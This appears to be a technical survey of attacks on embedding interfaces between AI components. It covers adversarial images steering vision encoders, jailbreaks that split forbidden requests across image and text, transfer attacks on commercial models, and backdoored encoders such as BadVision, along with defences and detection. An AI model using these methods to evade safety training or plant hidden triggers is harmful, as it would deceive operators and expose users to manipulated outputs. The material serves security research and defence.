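# Attacks and auditing at embedding interfaces between composed AI components

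## The vectors that AI components pass to one another

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a word, an image, a document or some other input. Models learn embeddings during training, and inputs with related content usually get vectors that point in similar directions. Many AI systems consist of several models, which often pass embeddings to one another without converting them to text. An embedding interface is a point where one component passes vectors to another.

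Engineers build such interfaces because no caption carries everything in a photograph, and because a language model that takes over another model's internal vectors can skip processing the same document again. But people cannot read, log and filter a list of four thousand numbers the way they can a text message between two programs. The components also tend to have different makers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application.

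### One photograph, one question

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, and answers in text. In the common design, an encoder turns the image into embeddings, a small network called a connector (or, in many papers, a projector) converts them into vectors the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. Suppose someone gives a model from Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family a photograph of two cats and types "What are those?" This example is adapted from *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to introduce an attack.

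Gemma 3 takes the photograph at 896 by 896 pixels. Its encoder, SigLIP, has about 417 million parameters. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and outputs one vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces these to 256. The connector then applies a learned linear projection to each one to match the width of the language model's own vectors.

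The question takes a shorter route. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up each token in the token table, a fixed list with one embedding per vocabulary item. Leaving out punctuation and any system instructions, the language model receives

h = (v₁, v₂, …, v₂₅₆, t_What, t_are, t_those)

where each v comes from the picture and each t from the table. It computes "two cats" from h. The picture's vectors enter, in the words of Wang and colleagues, "without any modality distinction": every slot holds a vector of the same width, and the same layers process them all. Designers can change this. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, built a variant with separate attention weights for the image slots. The plain version is nonetheless the usual starting point.

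How the connector is trained matters for security. Kim and colleagues describe the two training stages of LLaVA, a widely copied open design. The first stage trains only the connector, using images paired with captions, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. The second trains the connector and the language model together on questions and answers about images. Both stages reward correct output text without requiring an image vector to match the embedding of any word.

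Models based on LLaVA can also combine parts made by different groups. The version of LLaVA-More studied in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) joins OpenAI's CLIP encoder to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B through a connector that a third group trained.

Some newer models lack this interface. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) contrasts the modular design above with unified-vocabulary models, which also convert images into tokens and look them up in the same table as words. An image can then produce only rows from that table, as text does, although the rows for image content do not correspond to readable text.

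### What crosses the other boundaries

In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever finds documents and a language model, the generator, uses them to answer a question. An embedding model converts every document into a vector in advance, and a database stores the vectors. When a question arrives, the retriever embeds it and picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. The vectors therefore determine which documents the generator receives, but it usually receives them as ordinary text and never processes the vectors themselves.

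A soft prompt consists of vectors that are found by training and placed in the language model's input, and it need not correspond to any words. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) use this technique in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, where they freeze the whole language model and train only a few vectors placed before the text. Developers like soft prompts because a small file can specialise a large model.

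Adapters are a borderline case because an adapter is a small file of weight changes, usually in the LoRA format, and not a vector. They belong here because an adapter can alter every vector that a component sends out. *V-LynX* (Park, Lee and Sohn, 2026) added LoRA adapters to a frozen vision encoder so that it could process sound, drawn as a spectrogram, and produce vectors that the language model could use. *V-LynX* then trained further adapters in the language model.

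The newest interface joins two language models. As a language model processes text, each attention head in every layer computes a key vector and a value vector for each token. The model stores these in a KV cache to avoid processing the text again. One agent can pass this cache to another instead of a written message. The second agent can use the cache unchanged if both run the same architecture, but if they run different models, a learned function called a mapper translates it. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose main model delegates reading a web page to a cheaper model and receives a cache back. The main model then writes a patch without processing the page itself.

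### The token table and everything outside it

Llama 3's token table has 128,256 rows, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025). Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the round figure of 128,000 and puts the width of each row at 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter version. Any text a person types becomes a sequence of these rows, so an attacker using text can choose only from this fixed set at each position.

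The language model's layers multiply the incoming vector by matrices of weights, which works for any list of 4,096 numbers. No step checks whether the list appears in the embedding table. At 16 bits per number, a slot has room for 65,536 bits, while the choice of one token carries about 17.

A well-trained connector can produce vectors that are not close to any row of the table. Kim and colleagues checked this on a LLaVA model they had trained with Qwen2.5-3B as its language model. For each image patch, they searched the table for the word embedding with the most similar direction, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The best match scored about 0.1 for most patches, and the matching strings included "_DM" and "_status", which had nothing to do with the picture. The model could still use these vectors, since its output at the positions of cat patches included "tail" and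 "belly".

Park and colleagues found the same separation in four video models. The image and vocabulary vectors were nearly perpendicular on average. The mean image vector had a length between 26 and 45, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 for the mean vocabulary vector, and the ratio between them ranged from 67 to over 400. Part of that difference comes from averaging, because word embeddings point in many directions and partly cancel. But if the word embeddings are roughly equal in length, the pairwise distances they report imply that cancelling accounts for only a factor of about two to four.

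Findings differ somewhat on how completely image vectors are separated from the rows of the model's token embedding table. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that visual embeddings are already partly aligned with the language model's input space. This alignment affects how much a person could learn by translating image vectors into nearby words. It has little effect on the security argument, which requires only that the model accept and act on vectors that are not rows of the table. The measurements consistently show that it does. Rejecting every such vector would not be a workable defense, because the model would then reject every photograph.

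A text filter cannot check an off-table vector, because the filter takes strings as input and the vector has no string. Substituting the nearest word would give the filter "_DM" where the picture shows a cat. Beheshti and Xu (2026) make the same complaint in *KVMARK* about caches passed between agents, which conventional inspection and content moderation do not cover. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) cites earlier arguments that checking the visible text is insufficient there. An image classifier can still examine the photograph, and a moderation system can still read the answer, but neither examines what passes between the components.

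Although a model returns some output for every possible vector, an attacker still has to find a vector that produces the output they want. Kuratov and colleagues provide some reason to think that attackers often can, since they trained a single vector that made a frozen Llama 3.1 8B reproduce a chosen passage of up to 1,568 tokens. However, their search used the model's weights and could set the vector to any value, and many attackers can do neither.

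### How researchers describe and measure an attack

Cosine similarity is the standard measure of closeness between two embeddings, and the one Kim and colleagues used above:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so (1, 0) and (10, 0) score 1, while (1, 0) and (1, 1) score 0.71. A retriever that ranks by cosine similarity would therefore not distinguish a document's vector from the same vector multiplied by ten.

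Most attacks on these interfaces rest on gradient-based optimisation of an input. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Here the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey, write the targeted form of the problem in essence as

minimise L(F(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

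where F is the system, x the original input, δ the change, y the output the attacker wants, and L a measure of how far the actual output is from y. For the cat photograph, the gradient gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the answer "two dogs" more likely.

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make. Its meaning depends on the norm p. Under the common choice p = ∞, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value in the photograph change by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. With p = 0, the budget limits how many values may change but not by how much. Two papers that both report "small" perturbations may therefore have tested quite different attackers.

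Computing a gradient through a component requires its weights, and an attacker who knows them has white-box access. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. The narrower sense is more useful for a composed system because access can differ between components. Anyone who downloads SigLIP has white-box access to that encoder, even if the language model that receives its embeddings runs only on a company's server. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about the internals and can only send queries. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access; the rest assume something in between or test several levels.

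A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a component, and the trigger is the input pattern that activates it. In the illustration from Wang and colleagues, a tampered language model answers normally but replies "Stupid" when the question contains the word "OpenAI". Ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless the tests happen to include the trigger.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's stated goal is met. It depends on the goal, the model and the test set, and can change considerably when any of them changes. In *FreqDoor*, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) planted a backdoor that an almost invisible image pattern activates. On LLaVA, it succeeded 98.4% of the time when the task was to caption photographs and 79.6% when the task was to answer questions about them. Because some models misbehave without any attack, Baser and colleagues report how much the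 rate changes from the same model's baseline without cache transfer.

### Four positions and three harms

The weakest attacker controls only the input, such as an uploaded photograph or a web page that the system will later fetch. The system's own encoder turns that input into vectors, so the attacker can reach only vectors that the encoder and connector produce from some permitted image. This is a much smaller set than all vectors of the right width. Much of the research appears to concern this kind of attack, since 58 of the 65 works in the survey by Jain and colleagues involve images or video.

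A supplier provides a component that someone else installs, such as an encoder, a connector, an adapter or a mapper. Prodhan and colleagues name a model developer, a third-party provider or a malicious fine-tuning service as likely suppliers. The supplier by definition has white-box access to the component and can plant a backdoor before the buyer tests it. But the supplier may have no contact with the system after installation, in which case someone else has to present the trigger.

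Other attackers can write vectors directly. They may have permission to add entries to a document database, or use a server that accepts embeddings in place of text. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) studies the database case, in which the attacker replaces a genuine embedding with an altered one and hides data in the difference between them. Because these attackers bypass the encoder, they can use any vector, including those that match no entry in the token table.

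The last attacker position is in transit, between an honest sender and an honest receiver. Beheshti and Xu assume an attacker who intercepts a cache on its way from one agent to the next, modifies it and passes it on, so that the altered vectors arrive under a trusted sender's name. Cryptographic signatures added at the transport layer can expose this substitution, but the same paper points out that they do nothing against a compromised sender that signs its own malicious cache. A defence is therefore worth assessing only against a stated attacker position.

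The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers the first two positions well. For generative systems, it lists attackers' control over training data, queries, outside resources such as web pages, and the model. Writing or intercepting vectors doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, perhaps because the list treats the model as a single object with inputs and outputs.

Real attacks can also combine positions. In the cat example of Wang and colleagues, someone upstream has already planted the "OpenAI" backdoor in the language model. A different person, who knows the trigger and the model's weights but cannot change the weights, alters the photograph so that one of its vectors approximates the embedding of "OpenAI". The typed question is still "What are those?", so a filter that searches it for the trigger finds nothing.

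The harms follow the usual division in computer security into wrong behaviour, leaked data and lost service. Wrong behaviour means that the system produces what the attacker wants instead of what its operator intended, such as a false caption or a harmful answer it should have refused. Vassilev and colleagues classify the circumvention of safety restrictions separately, but at an embedding interface the same altered vector can serve either purpose. Leaked data covers private text recovered from stored embeddings and secrets smuggled out inside them. Lost service means that the system becomes slow, useless or unavailable to its legitimate users. A sophisticated attack is not always needed, since Baser and colleagues found that repeatedly passing a cache between models was enough to erode the receiving model's capability.

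## Images altered to control what a vision encoder outputs

A vision-language model's answer about a photograph depends on the vectors its encoder produces, so an attacker who knows only the encoder can change the answer by altering the photograph. The attacker picks a target embedding, such as the encoder's output for another picture, and makes small changes to the pixels until the altered image's embedding is close to the target. The language model then receives vectors that describe the wrong picture. The attacker does not need to query the language model or even know which one it is.

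The objective is a special case of the problem that Jain and colleagues set out for whole systems. The encoder E takes the place of the system F, and a target vector t takes the place of the desired text:

maximise cos(E(x + δ), t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

For the photograph of two cats, t could be the embedding of a photograph of two dogs. If the language model has a planted backdoor, t can be the backdoor's trigger. An untargeted version drops t and pushes E(x + δ) away from E(x), so that the answer is wrong but the attacker does not choose which wrong answer the model gives.

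If the altered picture of cats had exactly the same embedding as the picture of dogs, a captioner, a classifier and an image search engine that all take their input from the encoder E would treat it as the picture of dogs. The embedding is the only information they have about the picture. One altered image can therefore affect every system that shares the encoder, including systems built after the attacker made the image. In practice the match is only approximate, and these components differ in how close it must be for the attack to work.

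Many systems share encoders. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP with its weights unchanged. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) point out in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* that the 3-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of the Qwen model they studied use the same encoder, which accounts for 18% of the smaller model's parameters and 0.9% of the larger one's. Attacking the encoder alone is also much faster. On the smaller Qwen model it took them about 100 seconds per image, while optimising through the whole model had produced nothing after more than 20 minutes.

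### From jailbreaks to a general attack

In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) used the vision encoder to get around a language model's safety training. They split a forbidden request into a vague, harmless-looking typed question and an altered image that supplied the forbidden subject. The models had been trained to refuse forbidden text, and the typed question contained none. The attack required CLIP's vision encoder and 10 to 15 minutes on one modest GPU.

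Shayegani and colleagues altered images to match four kinds of target embedding: CLIP's text embedding of harmful words, and its embeddings of pictures showing the words, the corresponding object, or both. Human annotators judged whether the answers to 6,400 queries across eight prohibited categories were harmful. Targets made from pictures with both words and object worked best, succeeding 87% of the time on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Text targets succeeded less than 1% of the time on either model. Shayegani and colleagues warn that the lower rate on LLaMA-Adapter V2 does not mean it is safer, because it is worse at understanding images.

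The same method could also hijack an innocent request. When a user asked for help with a task such as writing a cover letter, content from the altered image appeared in LLaVA's reply 81% of the time with the best targets. All these rates are hard to compare with those of later studies that fixed a pixel budget, because the published algorithm does not enforce one and stops once the two embeddings are close enough.

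In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) studied the general attack without the jailbreak. They worked mainly with ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which place images, text and sound in one shared embedding space. For each of 100 photographs, they picked an unrelated text label at random and used its embedding as the target. The first downstream component they tested was a zero-shot classifier, which assigns each image the label whose embedding is closest to the image's own.

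The attacks needed only small perturbation budgets. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between a genuine photograph and its own label was 0.29. At a budget of 1/255, the altered photographs reached 0.57 with the false label, and the classifier chose that label 93% of the time. At 4/255 it chose the false label every time, and at 16/255 the similarity was 0.96. The altered photographs matched false labels much more closely than real photographs match true ones because training aligns images and labels only loosely, while an attacker can optimise the similarity directly.

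Zhang and colleagues then passed the same embeddings to an image generator that had not been used in the optimisation. At 16/255, a separate classifier assigned the attacker's label to 64% of the generated pictures. It assigned the correct label to only 42% of the pictures generated from unaltered photographs, so the generator's poor quality probably lowered the attack's success rate.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines which of the encoder's outputs to attack. CLIP produces one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch. Zero-shot classifiers use the summary vector, but LLaVA and similar models use the patch vectors. An image that matches the target in its summary vector may not match it in its patch vectors, and vice versa. Under simplifying assumptions, Mei and colleagues show that a disturbance aimed at the summary vector is weaker in the patch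 vectors, scaled by a factor of at most about 3/√n for n patches. This factor is about 0.19 for the CLIP model they attacked, which has 256 patches.

Their experiments support this. They used the untargeted attack and scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 115.5 on clean images from COCO, a standard photograph collection. At a budget of 4/255, attacking the summary vector lowered the score to 25.5, and attacking the patch vectors lowered it to 7.1. Attacking both at once was less effective than attacking the patch vectors alone, lowering the score to 10.5.

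Averaged over three models, the patch attack cut caption scores on COCO by 94.5% and accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images, by 75.7%. Accuracy on VQAv2, whose questions are more general, fell by only 45.2%. Mei and colleagues found that the models attended more to the user's words when answering questions than when writing captions, which would give the image less influence. People can also guess the answers to many such questions without the picture, which may contribute. Attacks through the whole model still have an advantage. The strongest one Mei and colleagues compared reduced LLaVA's TextVQA accuracy to zero, while the encoder-only attack left it at about 10%.

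Zini and colleagues tested four newer open models: Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision. They used perturbation budgets from 0.05 to 0.20 of the pixel range, or roughly 13/255 to 51/255. Untargeted attacks succeeded between 93% and 99.8% of the time, and the smallest budget worked nearly as well as the largest. Targeted attacks, tested with 1,000 randomly paired source and target images, succeeded much less often. The best rates were 47% on Granite-Vision, 30% on FastVLM, 25% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

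The low targeted success rates are weak evidence of resistance. Some gap between targeted and untargeted rates is expected, because it is harder to push an embedding to a particular place than to push it somewhere wrong. Zini and colleagues also ran only 50 optimisation steps per image, while Zhang and colleagues ran up to 7,500 in their white-box tests. Phi-3.5-Vision's 2% did not rise with the budget, which suggests either real resistance or an attack poorly suited to its encoder. A language model judged success, and at rates this low its mistakes could account for part of the figure.

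### The modality gap

The modality gap probably explains why text targets failed in *Jailbreak in Pieces*. In CLIP and similar encoders, image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions, even when their content matches. A photograph of a dog lies closer to the caption "a dog" than to the caption "a lamp", but photographs as a group still lie apart from captions. This gap is within the encoder's own space, and differs from the distance between image vectors and a language model's token table. Shayegani and colleagues suspected that an image optimised towards a caption ends up far from real images, and that the language model then handles it poorly.

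Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, turned that idea into part of the objective. They subtract the average image embedding from the average text embedding and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction ĝ, the modality axis, which points from images towards text. Writing z for the altered image's embedding, with z and t both scaled to length 1, the attack is

maximise ⟨z, t⟩ + λ⟨t − z, ĝ⟩ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

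where ⟨a, b⟩ is the dot product. The first term is the cosine similarity with the target. The second, which they call the signed separation along the modality axis, grows as z moves back towards the image side. The weight λ balances the two, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary attack.

Since t and ĝ are fixed, this is the same as maximising ⟨z, t − λĝ⟩. The attacker is still aiming at a single point, the caption's embedding shifted towards the images. In a made-up two-dimensional space where the first number records modality and the second records content, t = (0.6, 0.8), ĝ = (1, 0) and λ = 0.5 give a shifted target of (0.1, 0.8). The shift leaves the content unchanged and removes most of what marked the vector as text.

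Sawai and Zhou chose λ without querying any consumer, by adjusting it until the altered images had the same average position along the axis as clean ones. This gave a λ of 0.5 for OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP, and 0.4 for ImageBind. They then attacked 350 photographs from ImageNet-V2 with a budget of 32/255 and random target classes. The consumers were a zero-shot classifier and two versions of ClipCap, which generates captions from CLIP embeddings.

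The test for a successful caption is lenient. The attacker's class only has to be among the ten class names, out of 1,000, whose embeddings are closest to the caption's. Captions of clean images pass 2.0% of the time for one captioner and 1.7% for the other, so accidental matches explain little of the result.

| Encoder and consumer | Success without the gap term | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
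| OpenCLIP, zero-shot classifier | 100% | 100% |
| OpenCLIP, captioner trained on COCO | 44.0% | 57.4% |
| OpenCLIP, captioner trained on Conceptual Captions | 55.7% | 64.9% |
| ImageBind, captioner | 45% | 56% |
| ImageBind, image generator | 81% | 90% |
| ImageBind, image retrieval | 62% | 53% |

The OpenCLIP rows give each attack's best result over a range of similarity levels. The ImageBind rows, which come from 100 images, give the success rate when similarity with the target first reaches 0.7. When Sawai and Zhou replaced ĝ with a random direction, the success rate on the COCO captioner fell to 37.1%, so the gain comes from ĝ specifically and not merely from adding a second term.

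Success against one consumer of an encoder is neither an upper nor a lower bound on success against the others. Both attacks succeeded 100% of the time against the classifier, but only 44% and 57% of the time against the captioner. Testing only the classifier would therefore overstate the risk to the captioner and miss the 13-point difference between the attacks. On ImageBind, success on retrieval and captioning moved in opposite directions, so a change that strengthens an attack on one consumer can weaken it on another.

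An earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They attacked ImageBind using only queries and stopped as soon as the classifier gave the false label. The attack fooled the classifier 98% of the time, but none of the pictures generated from those embeddings had the attacker's label as its top classification. After many more queries, 38% of the generated pictures did, while the classifier's rate stayed at 98%. The classifier gives the false label if the embedding is even slightly closer to that label than to any other. A generator builds its whole output from the embedding, so the embedding has to match the target more closely.

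It is not settled why the image side works better. Sawai and Zhou found that even a captioner trained on text embeddings did better with image-side vectors than with text-side ones, at 72.0% against 57.4%. This counts against the natural explanation, that captioners handle image-side vectors best because they learn from image embeddings. GapAttack's advantage over the strongest earlier attack also varied, from 1.0 to 9.2 percentage points across the four captioning settings in their main comparison.

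### Access to the encoder and the size of the change

All the attacks described so far, except the query-based one, assume white-box access to the encoder. That is realistic for open models and for products built on a public encoder, but the companies behind the leading commercial models do not release their encoders' weights.

GapAttack's budget of 32/255 lets each colour value shift by an eighth of its full range, which may be visible in smooth areas such as sky. VEAttack needed only 2/255 or 4/255 to ruin captions, and Zhang and colleagues needed 1/255 to control a classifier. GapAttack's large budget is therefore not evidence that fooling an encoder takes a large change. Sawai and Zhou report no results at smaller budgets, so it is unclear how well the method would steer a captioner with an alteration nobody could see.

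Ordinary image processing can make these attacks much less successful if the attacker has not prepared for it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, saving the altered photographs as JPEG files cut the attack's success rate on ImageBind's classifier from 100% to 5%. When they built an approximation of JPEG into the optimisation, success on compressed images rose to 88%. Sawai and Zhou did not adapt their attack to compression. Its best captioning rate on compressed images was 35% on ImageBind, against 31% without the gap term, and the two versions were practically equal when averaged over five similarity levels. The gap term's advantage may therefore be lost on websites that recompress uploads.

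*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports that strong random transformations of the image restored a model's performance from near zero to about that of models with encoders trained to resist attack. The attacker knew the model's weights and gradients but not that the user would transform the image. Even when the attacker optimised through the whole model, the attack did its damage mainly through the encoder, which is why disturbing the image was enough. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a generative model to redraw the image, and reports near-zero attack success on ImageBind.

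### Transfer to other encoders

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can make the image using a different encoder, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer. Evidence from before 2026 mostly suggested that such images transfer poorly to unfamiliar models.

Zhang and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on how closely the target model was related to the model used to make the image. ImageBind was built from a version of CLIP with a vision transformer, and AudioCLIP from one with a ResNet-50, an older kind of network. Images made on the transformer version of OpenCLIP worked on ImageBind 100% of the time and on AudioCLIP 1% of the time. For images made on the ResNet version, the rates were 0% and 88%. Optimising each image on both versions together gave success rates of 100% and 90%.

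Each target in those last figures still had a close relative among the surrogates, so the figures do not show a general solution. The AudioCLIP result also came from a partly trained version that remained close to CLIP, and the images did not transfer to the finished version. Only 3% of the images transferred directly to Titan, Amazon's proprietary embedding model. Starting a search from those images, with about 18,000 queries per image, raised success to 42% and cost roughly a dollar an image.

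VEAttack also transferred unevenly. Images made on plain CLIP at 16/255 cut MiniGPT-4's caption score from 96.7 to 55.2, but cut the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by only 5 to 6%, even though Qwen-VL's encoder is a larger CLIP model. Images made on a CLIP encoder hardened against attack transferred better, cutting MiniGPT-4's score to 8.9 and mPLUG-Owl2's from 132.3 to 88.0. Mei and colleagues argue that small quirks are enough to fool plain CLIP, while fooling the hardened encoder takes larger distortions that damage other encoders too.

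*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports the most thorough negative result. It covered more than 40 models and looked for a single image that would make many of them answer harmful requests. Images optimised on some models did not transfer broadly to others. Transfer failed even between models that started from identical weights, if one had one stage of vision-language training and the other had two.

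*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three public CLIP encoders as surrogates to attack ten leading commercial models, which were fairly current as of September. Its method succeeded 77.1% of the time on average. With the same surrogates, two earlier methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, succeeded 36.2% and 44.0% of the time. On GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 29.1% with M-Attack to 77.2% with the new method.

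Nie and colleagues argue that earlier attacks transferred badly because they matched only the surrogate's final layer. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment, a score for how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs. The strongest resemblance between a surrogate and a target was not always at the final layers, and images and text were already well aligned several layers earlier. They therefore optimise over a group of late layers and favour changes that work consistently across all the surrogates, which makes the perturbation less dependent on the peculiarities of one encoder.

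In October 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues reported similar success with a different method in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They used five surrogates, a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 pairs of source and target images. Each target model described both the altered image and the attacker's chosen image, and GPT-4o scored how similar the descriptions were, with 0.5 or more counting as success. The average success rate across six commercial models was 75.0%. Success rates for the seven older methods they compared ranged from 0.1% to 58.9%. The 0.1% result means that GPT-4o hardly ever counted unrelated descriptions as a match.

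Jia and colleagues repeated the test on five newer models in August 2026. The average fell to 66.7%, but not every new model was harder to fool.

| Company | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 69.6% | GPT-5.6, three versions: 55.7% to 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |

Filtering the images first was only a partial defence. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, the attack's success rate fell from 85.5% with no defence to between 58.7% and 80.3% with one of six common filters. JPEG compression was the least effective filter. On the same set, success dropped to 69.2% when the attack matched only the summary vector instead of also matching groups of patches. This large drop is consistent with VEAttack's results.

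*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) adds evidence that these attacks can also transfer to encoders that are not relatives of CLIP. The six open models it tested had encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2 families, and its method outperformed earlier ones on five of them. But *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, which it attributes to the larger difference between surrogate and target.

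The positive and negative results are compatible because the attacks had different goals. Nie, Jia and their colleagues mostly wanted a model to describe the wrong scene. Encoders trained on similar data have to represent a street market in roughly similar ways, so an attacker can target the features they share. The 2024 jailbreaks were optimised through whole models to produce harmful answers, and probably relied on details of each language model and of how it received the image. An attacker without the weights can now often make commercial models misdescribe a picture, but there is much weaker evidence that one image can make models it was not optimised on produce harmful answers despite their safety training. Misdescription is still harmful in some settings. Nie and colleagues also got unsafe images past content moderation, and found that increasing the models' reasoning effort did not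 reliably protect them.

### Audio encoders

The same objective works on audio. Zhang and colleagues altered recordings so that their embeddings approached those of unrelated text labels. At a perturbation of 0.05, classifiers built on ImageBind and AudioCLIP chose the attacker's label 100% and 99% of the time. At 0.005, the rates were 13% and 93%. These rates don't show that AudioCLIP is the weaker encoder, because it takes a raw waveform and ImageBind takes a spectrogram, so a perturbation of the same size changes the sound differently. Audio has been studied far less than images, and only 9 of the 65 works in the survey by Jain and colleagues involve it.

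## Backdoored encoders, connectors and adapters

Unlike an attacker who can alter only a photograph, a supplier can change the encoder, connector or adapter itself and choose in advance which inputs will produce the wrong vectors. Developers accept this risk because training their own parts is expensive. CLIP, for instance, was trained on more than 400 million image-text pairs. Soft prompts and the mappers that translate KV caches carry the same risk because they are also supplied already trained.

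### Encoders that substitute one picture for another

BadEncoder, an attack published in 2022, targets image classifiers. The attacker further trains a finished encoder so that any image stamped with a white square gets an embedding the attacker has chosen. A classifier built on the encoder then misclassifies the image.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) extended the idea to vision-language models. These are harder to attack because the attacker wants all of the output that the language model receives to describe the wrong scene. That output can contain more than 40,000 numbers, while a classifier's summary vector may have only 512.

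Their attack, BadVision, starts with the trigger. Instead of a white square, it uses a faint noise pattern with a budget of 8/255, the same for every image. The attacker searches for a pattern that already moves the clean encoder's output towards the embedding of a target image, such as a cat on a carpet. Because the trigger does part of the work, the encoder needs less alteration afterwards. The attacker then fixes the pattern and retrains the encoder. Leaving out one term that serves to evade detection, the training objective is

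minimise −cos(E′(x + Δ), E(x\*)) − λ cos(E′(x), E(x)), averaged over images x

where E is the original encoder, E′ the altered one, Δ the trigger, x\* the target image and λ a weight. The term containing Δ rewards the altered encoder for giving every triggered image the target's embedding. The λ term rewards it for giving every clean image the same embedding as before. The training used 5,000 images from a public collection, which did not have to resemble the encoder's original training data.

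The λ term is also why models built on the encoder inherit the backdoor. Many developers freeze the encoder and train only the connector and the language model. E′ gives nearly the same vectors as E on clean images, so this training proceeds normally, and it doesn't correct the encoder's response to the trigger, which never appears in the training images. When a triggered image arrives later, the connector receives vectors close to E(x\*) and translates them as it would for a real picture of the cat. This argument applies to any language model, but it assumes the encoder stays frozen, since further training might weaken the backdoor.

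Liu and Zhang moved an altered CLIP encoder from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 to the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on both, with no extra training. ImgTrojan, an earlier attack that alters the connector and the language model, had to be trained separately for each size and succeeded 86.3% and 65.7% of the time.

They also tested captions on images from five datasets, counting an attack as successful when the caption described the attacker's target. With CLIP and LLaVA, the average similarity between triggered images and the target rose from about 0.29 to 0.85, and the success rate was 100% on every dataset. Clean images kept a similarity of about 0.95 with their old embeddings. With the EVA encoder and MiniGPT-4, the success rate was 98% or 99%. The trigger alone does not explain these results, because a single universal noise pattern applied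 to the unaltered encoders succeeded only 10% to 53% of the time on CLIP and at most 3% on EVA.

BadEncoder did much worse on CLIP, succeeding only 2.2% of the time on average. It also damaged the encoder, whose embeddings of clean images had a similarity of only about 0.55 with the originals. On EVA, it succeeded at least 99% of the time. Prodhan and colleagues report a similar failure on BLIP-2, another vision-language model, where BadEncoder never succeeded and the captions of clean images became almost useless. An attack designed for classifiers can therefore fail on a vision-language model and damage it so badly that a buyer would notice.

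Across eight captioning and question-answering benchmarks, BadVision's altered encoder lowered LLaVA's scores by an average of 1.4 points on clean images, while triggered images caused an average relative error of 77.6%. With the trigger present, LLaVA still answered about 35% of questions correctly on two of the benchmarks, but much of this was guessing. Over a third of the questions had only two possible answers, and LLaVA got 54% of those right, compared with under 15% of open-ended questions.

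The language model receives a consistent description of the wrong scene, so it can also answer follow-up questions consistently. A user who doubts the first caption and asks for more detail is likely to get more detail about the cat. Backdoors that insert a fixed sentence into every reply are easier to notice.

### Scanning an encoder for a backdoor

A buyer can look for a targeted backdoor without knowing its trigger, because the trigger makes many different images produce almost the same embedding. DECREE, a detector for pre-trained encoders, searches for a small pattern that has this effect on unrelated images. A backdoored encoder usually needs only a small pattern, while a clean one needs a large pattern. DECREE divides the size of the pattern it finds by the largest possible size and treats a result below 0.1 as a sign of a backdoor. The method doesn't require knowledge of the attacker's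 target or of what the buyer will use the encoder for.

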